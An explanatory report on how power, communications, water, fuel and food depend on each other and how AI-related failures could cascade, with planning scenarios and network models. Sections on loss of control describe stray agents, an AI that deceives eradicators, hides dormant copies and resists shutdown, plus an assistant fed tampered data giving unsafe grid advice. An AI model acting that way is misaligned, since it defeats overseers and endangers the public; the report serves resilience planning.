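# Keeping food, power and communications running if advanced AI disrupts infrastructure

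## How power, communications, water, fuel and food depend on one another

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss quickly endangers life or public order, such as power, communications, water, fuel and food supply. These systems have different owners and regulators, and each operator can normally take the others for granted. That changes in a long failure, because none of the five systems can run for long without at least one of the others. Advanced AI adds new ways for such a failure to begin. Attackers may use it against a utility, or an AI system that helps to run a grid may malfunction or act against its operators' intent. The effects over the following hours and days depend largely on what each service needs and how much of it the operator keeps in store.

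Making a loaf of bread and getting it to a shop takes power, communications, water and fuel. The farmer pays by bank transfer for seed and for fertiliser, which a factory makes with natural gas and electricity. Tractors and combine harvesters burn diesel, and many steer by satellite signal. If the grain is damp, a dryer with electric fans and a gas or oil burner dries it enough to store. A diesel lorry takes it to the mill, where the miller adds mains water to the wheat and electric motors turn the rollers that grind it. The bakery needs water, cold storage for yeast, electricity for the mixers, and often gas for the ovens, whose burners need electric controls to light. A supermarket's computers send orders to the bakery over a data link. Another diesel lorry carries the bread to a depot and on to the shop, where the tills need electricity and the card reader needs a connection to a bank.

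Diesel supply depends on both electricity and communications. Electric pumps lift the fuel out of tanks at depots and filling stations, and lorry drivers pay with fuel cards that need a data link. A power cut therefore affects lorries too, a day or two later.

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and generators. Much of the machinery behind these services depends on OT, so a software fault can cut off a home's water or leave it without a working oven.

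### Four kinds of interdependency

Engineers call it a dependency when one system needs another, as a bakery needs the waterworks, and an interdependency when two systems need each other. Petit and Lewis (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, take both definitions from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary. Power and communications are the clearest example of an interdependency. Grid operators monitor and control their equipment over communication networks (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026, *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*), and those networks need the grid's electricity.

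Rinaldi and his co-authors sorted interdependencies into four kinds that can overlap. Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions for a course on health-care systems.

- Physical: each system needs a material output of the other. A railway brings coal to a power station, and the power station supplies the railway with electricity.
- Cyber: a system's state depends on information that reaches it through a network. Power grids depend in this way on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer systems with which a control room watches and operates distant equipment.
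- Geographic: one local event can disturb several systems because they stand close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same bridge. Neither affects the other on a normal day, but an explosion could cut both.
- Logical: the link runs through something else, often human decisions. When petrol is cheap, holidaymakers take to the roads and the roads jam.

Software faults can disrupt systems that have no physical connection. Two pumping stations hundreds of miles apart may run the same controller with the same flaw, so one fault could stop both at the same time. An inventory of shared software and suppliers might reveal this risk, which a map of pipes and cables would not show. Satellite timing is a known example of a shared dependency. Alves, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) point out in *6G Resilience* that mobile networks rely on navigation satellites to keep their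 equipment synchronised, and that this weakness can affect several sectors.

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each part that fails overloads others or cuts off something they need. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cascade that starts with a severe pandemic, though the later steps aren't specific to one. Utility staff fall ill or stay at home, so small blackouts after storms go unrepaired. Supply and demand on the grid become so unbalanced that power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff remain to restart them. The resulting large blackout stops phones, the internet, water utilities, and oil and gas extraction. Without these, freight transport fails too, so spare parts for the grid don't arrive and the repairs that could end the blackout stall.

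Denkenberger and colleagues call a dependence tight if a failure passes along it in under 24 hours, and loose if that takes days or months. A phone mast depends tightly on the grid, while the grid depends loosely on the factory that makes its spare transformers. Communications tend to depend tightly on other systems. Ganbold and colleagues simulated cascading failures in regions that US outage records for 2015–2023 show were repeatedly hard hit. In the worst scenarios, communication parts failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power buses, the junctions where power lines meet. The model covers weather damage, so this ratio should not be applied to other causes, but the higher failure rate for communications is consistent with what happened to real phone networks in 2025, described below.

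### Buffer time

Buffer time is how long a service keeps working after something it depends on has stopped. It can come from a battery, a diesel tank, a water tower or a shelf of tinned food. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures reach the buildings that house internet equipment, assumes that a facility without mains power goes offline only if the outage outlasts its batteries and stored fuel.

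The broadest figures on backup power are American and rather old. Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* analyses 3,174 surveys that the Department of Homeland Security conducted between January 2011 and September 2014. The median backup generator could run for 72 hours on the fuel already on site. The median uninterruptible power supply, typically a battery unit that bridges the gap until a generator starts, lasted two hours. The mean for generators, about 490 hours, is misleading because some burn piped natural gas and the survey recorded "indefinitely" as 365 days. Those generators can run only while the gas keeps flowing. Participation was voluntary and some groups were small (33 shops, 59 petroleum sites), so the figures are reliable only to roughly an order of magnitude.

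Phone masts have far less backup power. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, estimates in *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025) that about 20% of the country's mast sites have at least an hour of backup and 5% have at least six hours. Operators have a reason not to install more, since roughly 90% of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, and an hour of backup at every site would cost an estimated £0.9–1.8 billion. Ofcom also requires landline providers to offer customers who depend on their landline a way to reach the emergency services for at least an hour in a power cut. Some providers supply handsets that use a mobile signal, so this fallback depends on the same masts. Ofcom revised its guidance in June 2026, but the passage on masts in ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026) sets no number of hours.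 Portuguese masts have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*.

ASPR TRACIE, an American information service for health-care emergency planners, recommends that hospitals match their fuel projections to a 96-hour assessment of how long they can sustain themselves. According to DomPrep, a publication for emergency planners, food on shop shelves would last a few days at most once lorries stop.

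| Service | What provides the buffer | Typical buffer time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile masts, UK | Mostly batteries | 20% of sites last 1 hour or more; 5% last 6 hours or more | Ofcom |
| Mobile masts, Portugal | Batteries | 2–8 hours | INESC TEC |
| Hospitals, US | Diesel generators | Averages of 78–154 hours by type of hospital; planning figure 96 hours | Argonne; ASPR TRACIE |
| Water treatment works, US | Diesel generators | Average 96 hours; 11% of works have no backup | Argonne |
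| Water tanks | Stored water | Volume divided by hourly use | Local calculation |
| Petroleum sites, US | Diesel generators | Average 24 hours; 31% of sites have no backup | Argonne |
| Supermarket stock | Goods on shelves | A few days at most | DomPrep |

A typical buffer time for water tanks would not be useful because towns differ too much. A town that uses 12,000 cubic metres a day and stores 6,000 has a twelve-hour supply, provided the tank stands high enough to feed the taps by gravity. The petroleum row covers fuel facilities in general, but a filling station without a generator has no buffer, because it cannot pump fuel from its tanks when the power fails.

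### What fails first

If the power goes off and nobody delivers fuel, filling stations without generators stop at once, and so do most shops. In Argonne's data, 85% of shops had a generator, but most of those generators were there for life safety, meaning exit lights, alarms and emergency doors. Only 22% of them could carry the shop's core operations or its full load, so about one shop in five (22% of 85%, or 19%) had that much backup power. For food-processing plants, the figure is roughly one in four. Most bakeries and shops would therefore stop making and selling bread within minutes, while they still had plenty of food in the building. Shop staff could go on selling it with a cash box and a paper price list.

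About 80% of British mobile masts stop working within an hour of a power failure, and about 95% within six hours. Petroleum sites with an average diesel generator stop working at the end of the first day. Shop shelves would empty over the next few days if people could buy from them. The average water treatment works runs out of diesel after 96 hours, and hospitals run out after about 78 to 154 hours.

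A service can also run into trouble before its own reserves run out, because another service it depends on has stopped. A hospital with 112 hours of diesel but no stored water could no longer operate normally once the waterworks stopped at hour 96, even though it would have electricity for another 16 hours. To estimate how long a service can keep running, planners can list everything it needs, add the hour at which each supply stops to the number of hours the service can manage without it, and take the smallest total.

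Phone networks in Spain and Portugal failed much as this arithmetic would suggest in the blackout of April 2025, which lasted 16 hours by *SPARC*'s count. In Spain, small sites with little or no battery went down within half an hour, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* reports that the share of users in Portugal with no service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, and to more than a third that evening as batteries and generators ran down. Eight data-centre operators kept their Iberian sites running, but households without power for their routers could not reach them over home broadband. *SPARC* records that traffic at four large internet exchanges, where networks hand data to one another, fell by 33–70%.

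Backup systems can also fail when they are needed. During the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, some hospital backup systems failed to operate, according to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), which urges regular tests and maintenance.

### Twelve hours and two weeks

Among the American facilities with generators, 29% had less than a day of fuel and another 49% had between one and five days. Without refueling, at least 71% could run their generators through a twelve-hour power cut, but at least 78% would run out of fuel during a two-week cut.

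After that, sites depend on fuel deliveries. A hospital that empties its tank in 112 hours needs three tankfuls to run for two weeks, so it needs two deliveries on top of the fuel it started with. A facility with the median 72 hours of fuel needs four deliveries. Each delivery requires a depot that can pump, a tanker with fuel, a driver who has food and water at home, and a way to place the order. Thousands of other sites need the same tankers in the same week. Portugal ran into this problem in less than a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* quotes an executive of one mobile operator there, who said that most of its sites had at least six hours of backup power, but that refuelling generators became a bottleneck and the company had to rely on the civil protection authorities.

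This is why a two-week power cut is a different kind of problem from a twelve-hour one. For twelve hours, each facility runs on its own stores, and a planner can check them one building at a time. Over two weeks, the loose dependencies also matter, and the facilities must supply each other while all of them are failing. Adding a few hours of battery does not solve that problem. *SPARC* makes this point about data centres, where raising backup from 12 to 48 hours changes the outcome only for outages that last between 12 and 48 hours.

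### Withstanding a shock and recovering from it

Robustness is the ability to keep working through a shock, and recovery is the return of service after it has stopped. Alves and colleagues make a similar distinction for mobile networks, listing robustness separately from resilience, the "ability to recover, adapt, and evolve in the face of challenges". They observe that engineers can make a centralised system robust against known failures and still leave it exposed to unforeseen ones. This matters for AI-caused failures because few of them have a track record that engineers can design against.

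Short and long outages call for different purchases. A service is down for roughly the length of the outage minus its buffer, the time it can run on backup supplies. A phone mast with six hours of battery is down for six hours in a twelve-hour power cut, and doubling the battery eliminates that downtime. In a two-week cut, doubling the battery reduces downtime only from 330 hours to 324, while restoring the grid after one week reduces it to 162 hours, even with the original battery.

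Hospital planners invest in both robustness and quick recovery. ASPR TRACIE recommends placing generators above ground level, where floodwater is less likely to reach them, and installing external sockets so that a crew can quickly connect a portable generator if the hospital's own fails. The difference in cost between the two approaches is larger at the scale of a country. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $20 billion to harden the American grid against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon, and they want a backup plan even if the grid is hardened, because the hardening may fail. Replacing a large custom-built transformer takes months and sometimes years, so having a spare in storage can affect the length of an outage more than anything a utility does after the outage begins.

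Repair also depends on backup supplies that last a limited time. Crews need working phones and diesel for their vans, and the control room needs electricity. If backup power or fuel runs out before the grid is back, the outage lasts longer. A battery bought to cover the first few hours may therefore determine how soon recovery can start.

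## Deciding which AI-caused failures to plan for

How long a town waits for water depends partly on why the pumps stopped. If a faulty software update was the cause, the waterworks can go back to the old version and may have the mains full again by evening. If an intruder stopped the pumps, the intruder may stop them again an hour after the operator restarts them. In that case, the waterworks needs staff who can run the pumps by hand, and enough fuel and treatment chemicals to keep going while specialists search its network.

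No planner can foresee every way in which AI might cause an outage. It is more practical to sort the possibilities into scenario classes, groups of AI-caused failures that make similar demands on those who must keep services running. Six classes cover most of what governments and researchers were discussing in late 2026:

- AI-assisted attack: people break into systems with the help of AI tools.
- Stray agent: an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, acts outside its operators' intent.
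- Faulty change: software that an AI wrote, or that people installed in a hurry, breaks something.
- Loss of an AI service: an AI system that infrastructure has come to rely on stops working.
- Deliberate shut-off: authorities cut networks or power to stop an AI.
- Persistent AI: an AI system keeps working against the recovery.

One event can belong to several classes. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical grid company whose staff consult an AI assistant when equipment fails. Someone tampers with the information the assistant uses, so it recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. The strain on neighbouring systems grows, and other software reuses the same wrong information, which slows the recovery. The event starts as an attack,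 but if the company then turns the assistant off, its staff also have to manage without an AI service. For planning, the company needs to know what it will have to do in such an event, not which class the event belongs to.

### Five properties and what they decide

What fails determines which jobs staff must do by hand. How widely the failure spreads determines whether the next town can lend a generator or needs one itself. Planners can compare how long the failure is likely to last with a service's buffer time to see whether the service could keep running on its own stores or would need deliveries.

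The other two properties are easier to overlook. If the cause keeps acting, a quick restart may make matters worse. If outside help is unavailable, the plan can't rely on the equipment supplier, the national cyber agency or repair crews from another region.

| Scenario class | What fails | How widely | For how long | Does the cause keep acting? | Does outside help remain? | Evidence by December 2026 |
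|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack | Office computers; operational technology if intruders get that far | One organisation, or many in the same week | Hours to weeks | Yes, until the intruders are out | Yes, but many victims share it | Has happened: intrusions and some downtime |
| Stray agent | Whatever the agent can reach | Usually one organisation and its partners | Hours to days | Until someone stops the agent | Yes, including the AI's developer | Has happened in tests |
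| Faulty change | Every system with the changed software | One site to many countries | Hours to days | No | Yes, but the supplier has many customers to help | Hurried patching is under way; evidence of resulting outages is thin |
| Loss of an AI service | Tasks that staff have handed to AI | All customers of one provider | Hours to days; longer if the provider closes | No | Yes, except from others who use the same provider | Reliance is real; a serious infrastructure failure is only argued for |
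| Deliberate shut-off | Data centres and networks; at the extreme, power | A region to much of the world | Days to months | The AI may; the authorities also keep services off | Little, if neighbours are shut off too | Only argued for |
| Persistent AI | Anything reconnected too early | Possibly worldwide | Months, or no fixed end | Yes, and it adapts | Uncertain, and messages may be false | Only argued for |

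The durations are planning assumptions. An operator with better figures for its own equipment should use those.

### Attacks with AI tools

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, in several critical infrastructure sectors. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau named no victims and announced no arrests. An FBI alert in November covered a single automated hacking tool, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against sectors including energy, health care and telecommunications.

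*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes tools that automate every step of an attack, from the first scan of a target to the theft of data. The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as isolating a compromised system, to be automatic, with staff reviewing it afterwards. That is sensible for an office network, but a utility should be more careful, because automatically isolating a computer that a pump depends on could stop the pump even if the attacker did nothing more.

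The clearest official statement about infrastructure comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that by November the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The number of incidents is unclear, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

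CISA found that attackers were using the same methods against the same kinds of weakness as before, only faster and on more targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It describes them as faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people alone, but not novel. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's judgement that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

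If the agencies are right, each utility hit will suffer much the same damage as in an ordinary cyberattack, but more organizations will be hit in the same week. The specialist firm that a waterworks expects to call may get calls from a dozen other clients the same morning.

So far the reported harm is mostly to data and office systems. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports the NCSC as saying that some attacks caused downtime while others gave intruders a foothold for later activity. CISA's alert mentions no loss of power, water or phone service, and officials attributed most of the American technology outages of November 2026 to technical faults. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, writes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short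 of strategic expectations. A months-long national blackout would be a sharp break with that record. But Sulmeyer expects AI to change the factors that have held cyber operations back, some more than others.

The NCSC judged the attacks it saw in the autumn "not novel", but it expects worse to come. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A month earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

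Official assessments are also changing quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that on 3 November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the flood of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise. A planner who fills in the table once a year will be using old information for most of that year.

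### Agents that act outside their operators' intent

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026 some AI models got as far as real systems while their developers were running security tests on them. The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. This is indirect evidence about infrastructure, because the companies were testing their models' security skills and none of the models was running a grid.

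An AI agent could disrupt a utility through routine operating decisions, without hacking anything. Suppose a water company has an agent schedule its pumps to cut the electricity bill. The agent could let the tanks run low every afternoon, when power is expensive, and leave the town short of water when a main bursts. If staff notice and switch the agent off, the problem is over by the next day. The incident becomes serious if they don't notice, or if the agent controls so much equipment that switching it off stops the service.

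In the first hours, the company may not be able to tell a mistake by its own agent from an intrusion. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, also identified attribution as a key need. Until the company knows the cause, it is safer to assume that it is still active.

### Hurried software changes and lost AI services

AI speeds up both the writing of software and the discovery of flaws in it. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper that recommends the United States designate AI as critical infrastructure, cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. It also quotes an estimate by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code. Both figures are probably higher now.

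Operators have to install a fix for every flaw discovered. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems. By November, the agency's chief executive said, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and industrial devices, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month.

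More updates mean more chances for one to go wrong. If one update in a thousand stops the system it is meant to protect, an operator that installs ten updates a year would expect such a failure once a century, while one that installs 500 would expect it every two years. Testing each update on spare equipment lowers the risk but leaves a utility exposed to intruders for longer, and the NCSC now wants organisations to install important patches within hours. These figures describe how much software is changing and don't count the resulting outages, so the case for planning rests mainly on the fact that faulty updates were an ordinary cause of outages long before AI wrote any of them.

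Infrastructure companies have also begun to use AI in their routine work. ARI lists predictive maintenance, detecting unusual events and managing energy among the uses of AI on power grids. Only a few companies build the underlying models, so many organisations could lose the same service at once. Thapa and colleagues likewise note that shared models and update channels can expose otherwise independent organisations to a single fault. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should therefore be a core part of national AI strategy.

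At most utilities, losing an AI service would probably slow work down without stopping the supply. For example, engineers who had used a model to decide which transformers to inspect first would return to a fixed schedule. The utility would then depend on staff who know the old method, and it loses that skill as they retire. A company can estimate how long it could manage by listing, for each task it has handed to AI, who could do the work tomorrow and for how many days.

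### When control is costly to regain and when it is impossible

The remaining two classes start with a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot stop it by ordinary means. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers only cases where nobody controls the AI any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher bases a planning scheme on the difference between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible.

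A response can still succeed even if regaining control is extremely damaging, and governments need a plan for that case. They must first contain the AI by cutting off the data centres, networks or power it needs. They must then remove the threat before they can safely lift the restrictions, although recovery can begin earlier.

If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help. All the useful work has to happen beforehand, to change physical conditions so that regaining control in the same scenario would be extremely costly but possible. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a power system that people can shut down by hand, with controls that no network command can bypass, and that restarts only after two people have authenticated in person. Even if people could never regain control, humanity might survive, but with no say over its future.

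During such an event, an electricity or water company could not tell whether it would be able to regain control. It can plan on the assumption that it will, because a response plan is useful only in that case. Turning impossible scenarios into costly ones is mostly a job for governments and equipment designers, and Gruetzemacher concedes that it is unclear who could manage so large an effort. The examples also rest on the big assumption that systems that are secure today would hold against a superintelligent AI. But a hand-operated switch that software cannot override is also useful against an ordinary intruder, so an operator can install one without settling that question.

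Gruetzemacher further divides the extremely damaging incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, many systems may be reacting to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash, but no AI is trying to escape control. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-out that staff can reset quickly. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately resists control, and the authorities escalate step by step, keeping each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

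For someone waiting for a network to come back, the main difference is how long the outage lasts. A circuit breaker might keep the network off for an afternoon, whereas an escalation has no set end. Circuit breakers also carry a smaller risk. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect by default if anyone tampers with them. This is the right choice for containing an AI, but it means that a compromised breaker can cause an outage.

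### Networks or power shut off on purpose

Gruetzemacher grades containment measures from Class 0 to Class 2. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, and the public might never notice them. Class 1 covers wider shutdowns of computing, networks and autonomous robots. Class 2 means shutting down power and industrial production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. It is a last resort, for when an AI is about to take control from humanity permanently.

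Even Class 1 could be very damaging. Supply chains depend so heavily on digital systems that an interruption lasting days could cause severe shortages. Gruetzemacher also notes that natural gas supply could be particularly vulnerable during winter in cold countries.

On this account, a government should use a grade of containment only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the containment would. Hospitals and shops would therefore already be coping with the incident when a deliberate blackout began, and might have used up some of their reserves.

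*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers how extreme measures against a rogue AI would affect infrastructure. A global internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential functions of society. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion in space, could damage telecommunications, power and computing equipment. The extent of the damage is very uncertain because buildings would shield many of the devices inside them. The damage to power lines and substations could be catastrophic.

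The two measures would have very different recovery times. A switched-off network can come back within hours or days of an order to restore it, but replacing a grid's burnt-out transformers may take months or longer.

No government has yet cut power or networks to stop an AI, so the case for planning for this class of failure rests on argument alone. Unusually, the outage ends when someone decides to restore service, not when a repair is finished. An engineer who reconnects a town early could undo the containment, however badly the town needs the connection.

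Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation will make leaders more willing to order a necessary shut-off, because they will know that people can still eat and drink. That preparation might also make them more willing to act on a false alarm. To guard against this, Gruetzemacher would require very high confidence before any Class 2 measure, but admits that such confidence may not come quickly. Gruetzemacher also suggests that good preparation could deter an AI from attempting a takeover, though this is more speculative because it depends on how the AI weighs its chances.

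### An AI that works against recovery

Containing an AI doesn't necessarily remove it. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system could leave dormant copies, deceive the people trying to eradicate it, or restart once the restrictions ease. Lifting the restrictions too early would undo the containment.

One sure way to prevent this is to keep some of the restrictions indefinitely. Gruetzemacher gives the example of restoring power while keeping networks, including people's own devices, disconnected. Replacing the network and computing equipment would make people almost certain that the AI was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had nearly ended civilisation.

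The example gives planners an unfamiliar case in which there is power but no data networks for months. Ovens and pumps would have electricity, but card payments and shop orders would not go through, and the grid itself would be hard to run without its communication links. A plan that treats the return of power as the end of the emergency would fail in this case.

The evidence for a persistent AI comes from experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown. Gruetzemacher treats these results as grounds for concern about more capable systems, but the behavior observed falls far short of obstructing the recovery of a power grid. Human intruders already persist on a small scale by keeping access to a network after the first attack, so utilities will need to know how to check and rebuild their computers before reconnecting them even if a persistent AI never appears.

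### Choosing the cases to plan for

Six classes don't require six plans. A local utility could cover most of the ground with two demanding cases.

The first is an AI-assisted attack that disables office systems and some operational technology for two weeks, while neighbouring utilities are also under attack and AI services are unavailable. Such attacks have begun, though none is known to have gone this far. A utility that can get through this one should also manage most faulty changes, as well as most stray agents and lost AI services, which are usually shorter. However, the attack plan requires staff to disconnect their systems, and a disconnected system cannot download the supplier's repair for a faulty update. The plan should therefore include a safe way to bring software in by hand.

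In the second case, an official order keeps data networks off for three months after power returns, and no help comes from outside the region. This case represents both a deliberate shut-off and a persistent AI. The argument for preparing for it is theoretical, so a small utility has less reason to spend money on it, but working through it on paper costs little and may reveal an undocumented dependence on networks.

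National governments need to plan for a third case, in which they order the power shut off themselves. Before giving that order, they would have to know how many days hospitals, waterworks and food suppliers could last without power at that time of year, and how they would tell people when the power was coming back.

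## Tracing how a failure would spread

A planner who has a list of dependencies and buffer times can estimate which services will fail and when. For a small town, the planner can do this by hand. The example below uses invented figures for a town with one electricity substation, one telephone exchange that also carries data, one pumping station and one food depot. Each operator has told the planner how long the site can run without the things it needs.

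| Service | Without power | Without phone and data links | Without water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 8 hours, on batteries | – | Not affected |
| Pumping station | 24 hours, on diesel | 6 hours, with the pumps at their last setting | – |
| Food depot | 36 hours, on diesel | 24 hours, working from old orders | 4 hours, until fire rules close a building with no sprinklers |

The substation also depends on the exchange, but less urgently. Without a data link it keeps delivering power, but operators in the grid's control room can't monitor or switch it remotely.

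### A toy town, round by round

Suppose the substation fails at hour 0. In round 1, the planner counts only the loss of power. In each later round, the planner adds the knock-on effects of the failures already found and keeps the earliest hour at which each service fails.

| Round | Exchange stops | Pumping station stops | Depot closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no power from hour 0 | Hour 8 | Hour 24 | Hour 36 |
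| 2: no exchange from hour 8 | Hour 8 | Hour 14 | Hour 32 |
| 3: no water from hour 14 | Hour 8 | Hour 14 | Hour 18 |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. The depot has enough diesel for 36 hours but closes after 18, because the exchange's batteries run out and the pumps then stop because they have no data link.

More diesel at the depot would not keep it open any longer. Batteries that lasted 24 hours at the exchange would keep it open until hour 28, as would a worker at the pumping station who can run the pumps without the data link. The worker would probably cost less.

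The result also depends on where the failure starts. If a faulty software update stops the exchange at hour 0, the pumps stop at hour 6 and the depot closes at hour 10, even though the power stays on. If the same update stops the exchange and the pumping station together, the depot closes at hour 4.

The substation also needs the exchange when power is being restored. If engineers clear the fault by hour 6, the control room can switch the substation back on remotely, but by hour 10 the exchange has stopped working and someone has to drive to the substation.

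Aicardi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise this procedure in *A Column-Generation Approach to Length-Constrained Shortest Paths under Cascading Causal Failures*. They write each dependency as a rule that if everything in one group fails, everything in another group fails. A computer then applies the rules until no new one is triggered. In their 16-node example, two initial failures grow to six. A rule can require several failures at once, so it can describe a control centre that fails only when both its power routes are cut.

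The two groups need not be neighbours, so the rules can also cover distant sites that share only software, such as routers with the same operating system. But Aicardi and colleagues treat delays as negligible, so their procedure lists what fails without giving times. For the toy town, it would correctly list the exchange, the pumps and the depot, but that wouldn't help anyone decide where to send the first fuel tanker.

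### Two networks that need each other

A country has thousands of substations and exchanges, so some researchers study the average behaviour of large networks instead of tracing each site. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known model. It has two networks, such as power and communications, with equal numbers of nodes. Each node has one partner in the other network, and if either partner fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it is cut off from the largest connected piece of its own network.

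The failure then goes back and forth:

1. Random damage removes some power nodes, and their communication partners fail with them.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Nodes outside the largest piece fail, and so do their partners.
3. These losses break up the communication network, whose links run differently. Nodes outside its largest piece fail and take their power partners with them.
4. The removals continue, first in one network and then in the other, until both remaining pieces hold together.

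For networks with randomly placed links, the outcome follows from a short equation. Let k be the mean degree, which is the average number of links a node has within its own network. Let p be the fraction of nodes left after the first damage, and P the fraction still working at the end. Then

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

To survive, a node must escape the initial damage, which it does with probability p, and both it and its partner must have at least one link to the surviving part of their own networks. If P is the fraction of nodes that survive and k is the average number of links per node, a node in a random network has on average kP links to surviving nodes, and the chance that it has none is exp(−kP). The surviving fraction is therefore P = p(1 − exp(−kP))². The term in parentheses is squared because the condition applies in both networks. For a single network, the equation is the same without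 the square.

The pair can survive only if p is at least 2.4554/k, whereas a single network needs p to be above 1/k. With four links per node, these thresholds are about 0.61 and 0.25. In other words, a single network keeps a connected core until random damage has removed three-quarters of its nodes, but the pair collapses completely once the damage exceeds about 39%. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives these results:

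| Nodes left after the first damage | Still working: single network | Still working: each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

When damage is light, the dependence between networks does little harm. Near the threshold, slightly more damage cuts the share of working nodes from a third to zero. A single network shrinks gradually to nothing as damage increases, so its operators would get more warning.

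Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random damage. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs lose this advantage when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

The formula assumes randomly connected networks, so it gives misleading results for a real grid. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) maps Italy's 380-kilovolt grid as 310 nodes and 361 lines, a mean degree of about 2.3. If the communication network had the same mean degree, the threshold would be 1.05, so the pair would collapse with no damage at all, yet the Italian grid works. A random network with so few links leaves roughly a tenth of its nodes with no connection to anything, which no engineer would do when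 building a grid.

### What happened in Italy in 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues describe the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as a real cascade of this kind. They say power stations shut down, causing communication nodes to fail, which caused more power stations to break down. The blackout affected more than 56 million people, according to Johnson, of the University of Glasgow.

The official inquiry, UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), describes a different sequence. According to UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, the blackout began at 03:01, when current jumped from a Swiss power line to a tree and the line shut off. Attempts to reconnect it failed, and a neighbouring line took on a load it could carry for only about 15 minutes. At 03:11 the Swiss control centre phoned Rome and asked for Italy's imports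 to be cut by 300 megawatts, which was not enough. At 03:25 current also jumped from the overloaded line to a tree, probably because the hot cable had sagged.

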